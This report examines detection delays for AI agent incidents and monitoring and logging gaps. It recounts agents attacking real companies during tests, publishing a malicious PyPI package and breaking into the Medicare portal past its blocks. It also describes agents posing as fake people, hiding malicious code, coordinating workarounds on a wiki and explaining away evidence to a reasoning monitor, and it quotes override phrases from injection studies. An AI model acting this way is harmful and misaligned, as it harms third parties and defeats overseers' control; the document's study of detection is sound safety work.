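Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search that began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The company reviewed stored transcripts of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had identified three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. On 27 July, it notified all three organisations and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity.

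In each test, Claude had to attack a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines online. The instructions also did not limit where Claude could search.

In the most damaging case, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about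 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

No outsider had steered Claude. Anthropic had asked it for a break-in without listing the permitted targets, but nobody had authorised attacks on real companies.

Anthropic dates the earliest of these incidents only to April, so they went unrecognised for between 85 and 114 days. During that time, the company had step-by-step transcripts of the attacks, including passages in which Opus 4.7 identified its target as real. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It also names two missing safeguards: checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the test logs live.

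The US law firm Lowenstein Sandler fairly describes Anthropic's case as one in which nobody queried the logs. But Hugging Face detected its own intrusion, so the firm goes too far in saying that the victims in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases failed to identify the activity themselves.

Anthropic would probably not have found the attacks through occasional spot checks. Only six of the 141,006 runs contained an attack on a real organisation, so reading 1,000 runs at random would have given about a 4% chance of seeing one. Anthropic needed a reason to look specifically for internet access, which OpenAI's disclosure provided.

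### A January attack found in August

Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Its first search, done in July with an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for METR, which is to investigate the incidents independently. By then, the attack had gone unrecognised for six to eight months.

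Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. It could still have missed an attack if Claude misread the transcript.

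Such a search can only cover transcripts the company still has. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, the July search could not have found anything from before 25 April. A six-month limit would have erased the transcripts of the January attack before August.

Anthropic also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the three incidents it had reported in July. The filters that screen cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked all three. A separate safeguard in its coding product would have blocked two. A program that reads a model's written reasoning after the event caught the other incidents but missed the PyPI attack, because Claude repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation and the program also classified the attack as simulated. OpenAI has said that monitoring written reasoning would have exposed its agents before the July breach,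 but this may not apply to agents that explain away the evidence.

A monitor might do better if it is given the agent's tool results without the agent's interpretation of them. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the PyPI run in isolation, and they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly treated evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. Such a monitor would have had ample time to raise an alert, since Claude reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the package at about its 1,400th. The monitor would also have to recognise simulated systems correctly, or it would interrupt every realistic test.

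### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian case from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

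OpenAI told the government by email that the agent had used a public interface to run instructions on the server without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks.

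The times below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time. Some accounts date the breach to 18 June because it was still that day in the United States when it happened.

| Date | Event | Time since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 04:00–05:00 | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | At most 54 days |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | Almost 83 days |
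| 11 September, 14:12 | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 days |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | 88 days |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 days |

The detection time was at most 54 days, from the breach until OpenAI recognised what its agent had done. OpenAI then waited at least 29 more days before telling the agency. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He accepted that waiting had been a mistake and said it was better to inform people "even with partial information", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

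The warning then sat in an inbox for another day and a half. OpenAI had sent it to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. Staff spent the next four days, including a weekend, working out whether the warning was genuine.

Kwon also agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The agent had created a file on the agency's server and tried several times to get past its blocks, but no one at the agency had connected these signs with an intrusion.

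Anthropic gave notice much faster, three days after it identified its first incidents, but it later had to correct its first account. In July, it said that Claude had attacked real companies because Claude believed they were part of the exercise. After further experiments, it described Claude's reasoning as biased and its behaviour as reckless, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. The error in the first account did not harm the victims, because they could change their passwords and repair their systems without knowing why Claude had attacked them.

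### Three days at a British testing institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, noticed its own incident much sooner. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

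In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It posed as several made-up people and pressed the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

The unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July and went undetected for at most about three days. On the morning of 28 July, a security monitor flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began examining the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

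The alert came from a general monitor on the institute's network that nobody had designed to watch the test. It detected the agent's use of Tor, which the agent had turned to in order to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. An agent that contacted GitHub directly might have continued for longer, since the institute permitted ordinary internet traffic. For the same reason, a search for any sign of internet access, like the first pass of Anthropic's wider search, would have flagged runs in which nothing had gone wrong. AISI now plans to add monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope as they happen.

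### Posts on a forgotten wiki

Outside researchers reconstructed another incident, in which OpenAI's agents had used a public wiki as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a group led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September.

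According to Fortune (2026), the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround for the other agents on a backup page. The moderators therefore noticed a problem more than two months before the public learned the cause, though they may not have known that AI agents were writing the posts.

OpenAI probably knew before September as well. The researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses came to the site, and inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The detection time is uncertain because it is not public when the company first understood the activity.

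### Attacks by outsiders

Attacks from outside are harder to date because an agent's owner usually has no record of what the attacker did. One of the clearer cases is postmark-mcp, a plug-in that let agents send email through the Model Context Protocol. In version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, its author added code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The security firm Koi reported the change on 25 September, eight days later. This was a compromise, because an outsider's code determined where an agent's messages went, regardless of how well the model that drafted them behaved.

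In August 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's investigators dated the thefts to between 8 and 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft. The attackers used the tokens directly and did not need to steer the agent, so the agent was not compromised by the definition used here. A monitor that examined only the agent's decisions would have had nothing to flag.

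EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has no detection time because it has no known victims. Researchers could measure how long the flaw existed before anyone found it, or how long Microsoft took to fix it, but neither would show how soon a company would have noticed that someone was stealing its documents.

Campaigns that use agents as weapons can be hard to date for a different reason. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that the 2025 espionage campaign against about 30 organisations began in mid-September, which is when Anthropic says it detected suspicious activity. Either the company noticed the attack almost immediately or the article gives the detection date as the start.

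In AISI's tests, agents also tried to compromise other agents. In some of the 19 unauthorised actions, an agent hid instructions where it expected other people's AI coding assistants to read and follow them. AISI has found no resulting harm. For the owner of such an assistant, the attack would have been an ordinary prompt injection from a stranger, even though no human had planned it.

### The dates side by side

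The table includes incidents with a public recognition date and at least an approximate public start date. For DSEwiki, the recognition date is the date the researchers published, because OpenAI's own recognition date is unknown. "Overreach" means unauthorised action without an attacker.

| Incident | Situation | Start | Recognition | Time unnoticed | Notice to those affected | Who recognised it, and from what record |
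|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters third-party systems | Overreach | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6 to 8 months | After recognition; date not public | Anthropic, from stored transcripts |
| Three Claude models enter three organisations | Overreach | April 2026 for the earliest | 24 July 2026 | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 27 July | Anthropic, from stored transcripts |
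| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | Overreach | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | At most 54 days | 10 September | OpenAI, from stored runs |
| OpenAI agents post on DSEwiki | Overreach | June 2026 or earlier | 4 September 2026 | More than two months before the public knew | Not public | Outside researchers, from the wiki's edit history |
| Agents in AISI's test target real people | Overreach | 25 July 2026 at the earliest | 28 July 2026 | At most about 3 days | Before AISI's public report | AISI, from a network alert and then transcripts |
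| postmark-mcp copies users' email | Compromise | 17 September 2025 | 25 September 2025 | 8 days | 25 September, by public report | Outside researchers, from the plug-in's code |

For several other incidents, the sources do not give the dates needed to work out how long each went unnoticed. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that a model had attacked a real website in a test because the site's address matched a fictional target's name. OpenAI (2026) does not say when the attack began. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026), Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside organisation during a security test. Meta blamed a similar misconfiguration, and its account does not show how long the hack went unnoticed. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) gives 10 August as the date of the news report about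 the agent that altered a gym's booking system, but gives no date for the incident itself.

Among the cases involving overreach, AISI's had the shortest delay, and it was the only case in the table where a live alert led to recognition. Live monitoring may have shortened the delay, but AISI's agents also behaved more conspicuously by using Tor, and staff were on alert after OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier. One case is not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

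### Who noticed first

The organisation that ran the agents was the first to recognise four of the six incidents in the table, and outside researchers were the first to recognise the other two. No victim was the first to recognise any of them, although Hugging Face found its own intrusion in July.

Other people and programs interrupted parts of these attacks. PyPI's security systems removed Claude's malicious package within about an hour, the wiki's moderators deleted pages, and the GitHub maintainer rejected the hostile code. These responses limited the damage but did not alert the agents' operators. PyPI could remove the package without knowing that a test at Anthropic was still running, and Claude went on to prepare a second package in that test.

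Victims see only the part of an attack that reaches their own systems, and those with weak security may be even less likely to notice it. Claude got into the three organisations with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and an organisation with such weaknesses may not have anyone watching its logs.

Chance also affected some of the dates, as when Anthropic came across the January attack while collecting transcripts for another purpose.

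### Incidents missing from the record

A table of known incidents makes detection look faster than it is because it omits attacks that nobody has found. Suppose ten break-ins happen on the same day. Victims or operators discover four of them after 2, 5, 30 and 60 days, and the other six are still undiscovered after 270 days. The median detection time for the four known cases is 17.5 days. The median for all ten is more than 270 days, but nobody can calculate it while the six remain undiscovered.

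When a company searches old records and finds several months-old attacks at once, its published average detection time rises, even if its monitoring of new activity has improved. The long delays in Anthropic's rows partly reflect its decision to search further back.

Companies that keep transcripts and can afford to search them will also find more incidents. OpenAI is examining about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age, and the company has already notified more than 100 organisations. Few companies that only use agents could pay for such a search, and many would have no comparable transcripts. If two companies each had ten incidents, and one found nine in its records while the other learned of one from a customer, the more careful company would appear nine times as dangerous.

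The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review goes back only to November 2025, so it won't find earlier incidents. At the same inquiry, Anthropic said it had not found any cases involving Australian government websites. The reliability of that statement depends on how thorough its search was, and its first search had missed the January attack.

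What becomes public also depends on what companies choose to disclose. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes a voluntary framework under which OpenAI decides what to disclose. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Victims can also have reasons to stay silent. The security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the Medicare breach without mutual agreement.

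The number of unpublished cases may be large. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that leading AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may be minor or turn out to be harmless, so the number of actual break-ins may be lower.

Attacks by outsiders are probably the most underrepresented incidents in the table. The AI companies were looking for misconduct by their own agents, mostly in tests and training, where outsiders had little opportunity to interfere. An attacker who plants a false memory in a small firm's assistant has good reason to stay hidden, and the firm may never check for one. The single compromise in the table is therefore no evidence that such attacks are rare, and its eight-day delay is weak evidence of how long a typical one lasts.

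## What surveys and field data show about detection and logging

Nobody has published a representative figure for how long the failures of AI agents go unnoticed. That would require a broad sample of organisations that use agents, including those that have never found anything wrong. Security companies publish large annual studies of ordinary breaches, and in several surveys organisations report how well they can trace and stop their agents. These sources give a sense of scale, but many of their publishers and sponsors sell security products.

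### Fourteen days or 183

Mandiant, which Google owns, reports a median dwell time of 14 days for the targeted attacks it investigated in 2025. The victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases. An outside organisation told the victim in 34% of cases, and the attackers told the victim in the other 14%.

Attackers who demand a ransom have to contact the victim, which ends the dwell time. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Spies stay quiet so they can keep copying documents, and the median dwell time was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases involving North Koreans working as remote IT staff. Although the comparison is only an analogy, these slower cases are probably a better guide to a quietly compromised agent than the overall median, because a fraudulent employee, like such an agent, uses valid credentials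 for work that looks normal.

The annual study by IBM, which sells security products and consulting, gives much longer times. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), organisations took a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, or 247 days in total. The study draws on interviews about breaches at 602 organisations in 16 countries. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) states that the breaches happened between March 2025 and February 2026, and that the Ponemon Institute did the research while IBM sponsored and analysed it.

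Only the 183 days can be compared with Mandiant's 14, because the rest is time spent on containment. Part of the remaining gap comes from the choice of average. Suppose five firms discover intruders after 3, 8, 14, 60 and 830 days. The median is 14 days and the mean is 183, because the 830-day intrusion raises the mean without changing the median. The two studies also cover different victims and collect their dates differently, so the gap does not show that either is wrong.

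Neither figure is specific to compromised agents. Mandiant attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and system failures, and did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. IBM's average covers every kind of breach in its sample.

An intrusion with a short dwell time can still cause a large loss. Some criminal groups break into a company and then pass their access to a second, more dangerous group. Mandiant found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Staff who dismiss the first alert as minor may therefore have no time to reconsider before the second group arrives.

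Mandiant's longest cases were intrusions that used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM. They lasted an average of 393 days, while companies commonly delete logs after 90 days. A company that does this and discovers the intruder on day 393 has lost its records of the first 303 days, including how the intruder got in. Mandiant recommends keeping logs longer and storing them centrally. An operator can start doing both at any time, but only with logs that still exist.

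IBM's study also found that organisations making extensive use of AI and automation in security work detected and contained breaches faster. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* reports that organisations' own teams identified and contained breaches about 15% faster than outside providers. Both findings are correlations, and a company that can afford good tools and a large security team probably has other advantages too. Neither comparison separates tools in place from the start from tools bought later.

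### A vendor's estimate for agents

A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, provides the closest data on how long it takes to detect security incidents involving AI agents. Of the respondents, 47% had experienced such an incident in the past year, and detecting and responding to these incidents took hours or days. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, commissioned the survey.

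Zenity would benefit from alarming results, but respondents can only time incidents they noticed, which probably makes detection look faster than it is. The estimate also combines detection with response, so even a precise average would not show how long each took or supply the missing figure.

Surveys disagree on how common agent incidents are. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) puts the share with an incident in the past year at 65%, 18 percentage points higher than in the Zenity survey. The 65% figure comes from a survey with a different sponsor, Token Security. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* describes it as an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of respondents, or their respondents may have understood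 "incident" differently.

In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about one in five organisations reported an attack on an AI model or application. That category includes attacks on AI systems that are not agents, and excludes cases where an agent oversteps its limits with no attacker involved. Every organisation in the sample had suffered some kind of breach, so the figure does not apply to organisations in general.

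### What agent products document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), compiled mainly by university researchers, provides evidence about logging that does not depend on anyone's memory. It catalogues 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, using developers' public documents and correspondence. The index shows what developers tell customers about tracking and stopping an agent, but it contains no detection times.

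| Feature | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed record of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summary of the reasoning, without detailed tool records | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop it, although it runs by itself | 4 |
| Documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
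| No documented guardrails | 9 |

A product may show a record on the user's screen without storing it as a log. An on-screen record also helps only if somebody looks at it, and six of the business platforms can start an agent when an email arrives or a database changes, with no person involved while it works.

On some platforms, an operator can't stop one agent without stopping all of its agents or withdrawing the whole deployment. Acting on a false alarm therefore interrupts every agent. If Maria's firm had one agent answering customers and another sorting invoices, the technician might hesitate to halt both because of a doubtful alert about one.

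Responsibility for monitoring is also split. With HubSpot's Breeze, for example, a business can build its own agents from templates but cannot inspect the underlying model, and HubSpot cannot foresee every use. Staufer and colleagues found that such platforms generally offer optional guardrails and leave the customer to set them up. An agent can therefore start work with built-in controls switched off.

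People outside the organisation have even less information. Only seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a website can check, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. A website owner who finds a suspicious visit in a log may be unable to tell that an agent made it or warn the agent's operator.

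Staufer and colleagues recorded what they could find, so a blank entry does not prove that a feature is missing. A developer may keep logs without describing them publicly. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the researchers did not test the agents experimentally, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on their entries. The index is also more than nine months old, and these products change quickly.

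### What organisations know about their own agents

Organisations cannot monitor agents they do not know about. Salivio (2026) reports in *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* that 82% of respondents to the Token Security survey had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, yet 68% claimed strong visibility into their agents. If both figures cover all respondents, at least half gave both answers. Some were probably overconfident, but organisations with good monitoring are also more likely to find unknown agents, so finding one is not always a sign of failure.

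Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, run with the identity-software company Strata, comes closest to addressing the question of early and late controls. Most organisations surveyed were adapting existing tools instead of using systems built to discover and govern agents. Only 21% kept a real-time inventory of their agents, and 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in every environment.

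These findings do not establish that adapted tools cause poor tracing. Testing that would require comparing tracing in organisations that use adapted tools with tracing in similar organisations that use purpose-built ones. Even that comparison would not necessarily show the effect of designed-in controls, since a company can buy a purpose-built product two years after deploying its first agent. Strata also has a commercial interest in persuading companies that their existing tools are inadequate.

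It may also be unclear who should act on an alert. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* describes a January 2026 survey, also by the Cloud Security Alliance, of 228 IT and security professionals, only 15% of whom said their organisation had no agents in production. The survey found that responsibility for agents' logins and permissions was fragmented. If one team manages an agent's password and another manages its task, each may assume that the other is watching the agent.

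IBM reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. That figure means little without knowing how many of the other organisations also lacked them. IBM also reports that 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data. If the two questions meant the same thing and one in five organisations had an AI-related breach, the breach rate was about 31% among organisations without controls and 4% among those with them.

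That would be a large difference, but an organisation that has just had a breach may judge its earlier controls more harshly. The comparison also measures how often breaches happened, not how quickly anyone noticed them. IBM's account does not distinguish controls that were in place when the AI system started from those added later.

The ability to stop an agent affects containment time. ISACA, a professional association, asked more than 3,400 people who work in auditing, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology how quickly their organisations could halt an AI system because of a security incident (*AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*, 2026). Of those polled, 56% did not know and 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, about as long as OpenAI's new rules allow between an alert and a pause.

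European respondents were slightly less sure, as 59% did not know and 21% expected to need half an hour or less (ISACA, 2026). The "did not know" shares probably overstate the number of organisations where nobody knows, because an auditor may not know the answer even if the security team does.

In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% of respondents said that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Many of those who expected to halt a system within an hour were therefore guessing. ISACA has less commercial interest in the results than a company that sells agent monitoring, although it does sell training and certificates. Its questions covered AI systems in general, which are often easier to halt than an agent that has passed work to other agents.

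### Hostile text on the public web

Field studies have counted prompt injections on web pages. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of an October 2025 collection by Common Crawl, which archives public websites. They added a few thousand records from two services that scan the internet for connected machines. They looked for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", then checked the matches and removed articles and tutorials that only discussed prompt injection.

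Researchers confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About half of the 31,206 initial matches were not injections, so a filter that blocked every matching phrase would have blocked many harmless pages. About 87% of the confirmed injections were invisible to human visitors, often because they were in parts of the page that a browser does not display.

The websites' own operators wrote about 80% of these prompts, and most were not attempts to steal anything. The most common told the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Thousands of others were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems or to expose automated visitors, and about 1,500 were meant to improve someone's reputation.

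In the Common Crawl part of the search, roughly one page in 124,000 contained a recognisable injection. An agent that opened 1,000 pages at random would have about a 0.8% chance of encountering one. But agents do not browse at random, and sites with job listings had higher rates than others of similar popularity. The search would also have missed injections worded like ordinary invoices, the kind that defeated filters in laboratory tests.

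The injections lasted a long time. Khodayari and colleagues found archived copies from a year earlier for 8,620 of the affected Common Crawl pages, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection. This measures how long the text was available to agents, not how long a compromise took to detect, since a site operator who put the text there on purpose has no reason to remove it.

The researchers estimated how often such text works by giving 100 of the injections to 13 models in four formats and asking each model to summarise the page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models did so in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text, a format that removes the signs that the instruction was hidden. For commercial models whose weights are not public, the rate was 0.6% across all formats.

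Some of these injections failed for reasons other than the model resisting them. About a quarter of the runs with the raw web response ended in an error, mostly because the text was too long for the model. In six runs, the model identified the injection and followed it anyway. The models only had to write a summary, so a successful injection made them write the wrong text rather than send a file or make a payment.

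Google searched several editions of the same archive and found injections that were mainly pranks, attempts to promote businesses and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. Few tried to steal data, and those were crude. The number of injections Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes similar findings by the security company Forcepoint.

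Google sells AI models and security services, so it has reasons both to reassure customers and to warn them. Its finding that attacks were unsophisticated agrees with the independent study. Both studies counted attempts, and neither observed a real user's agent following an injected instruction. They also did not cover email, private documents or most social media. An attacker who wanted the tender document from Maria's firm would write to Maria directly, and a scan of public websites could not find that message.

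### Duties to record and duties to watch

The European Union's AI Act sets logging duties for "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by their purpose. An agent that scores job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but Maria's assistant, which drafts replies to suppliers, probably would not. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it at work.

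| Provision | Who must act | Duty | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider, through the system's design | Make the system able to record events automatically throughout its life | Record |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months | Keep |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months | Keep |
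| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and report serious incidents | Watch |

Article 12 legally requires logging to be built into the system. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the article lists specific contents only for certain biometric identification systems. A provider could record every tool call but omit the source of each stored memory, which an investigator would need to trace a poisoned note.

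The duty to monitor is less precise than the duty to keep logs, because Article 26(5) sets no maximum time for noticing a failure. A deployer must inform the provider and the authorities immediately once it has identified a serious incident, so the legal deadline starts only at detection. A deployer that monitors badly may break the law, but the date of its report alone would not show that.

Six months is about 183 days, the same as IBM's mean time to identify a breach. If a deployer kept logs for only the minimum period and took the average time to identify a breach, it would already be losing records from the breach's first day when it discovered it. The law allows longer retention, subject to data protection rules. Both retention duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and when a company rents an agent, the supplier may hold most of the logs.

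None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. European data therefore cannot yet show whether the logging rules shorten detection time.

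Official guidance on agents is voluntary and often recommends more than logging. The Australian Signals Directorate, for example, recommends both logging by default and live monitoring. NIST's request for information on agent security collects evidence from industry and researchers but imposes no duties.
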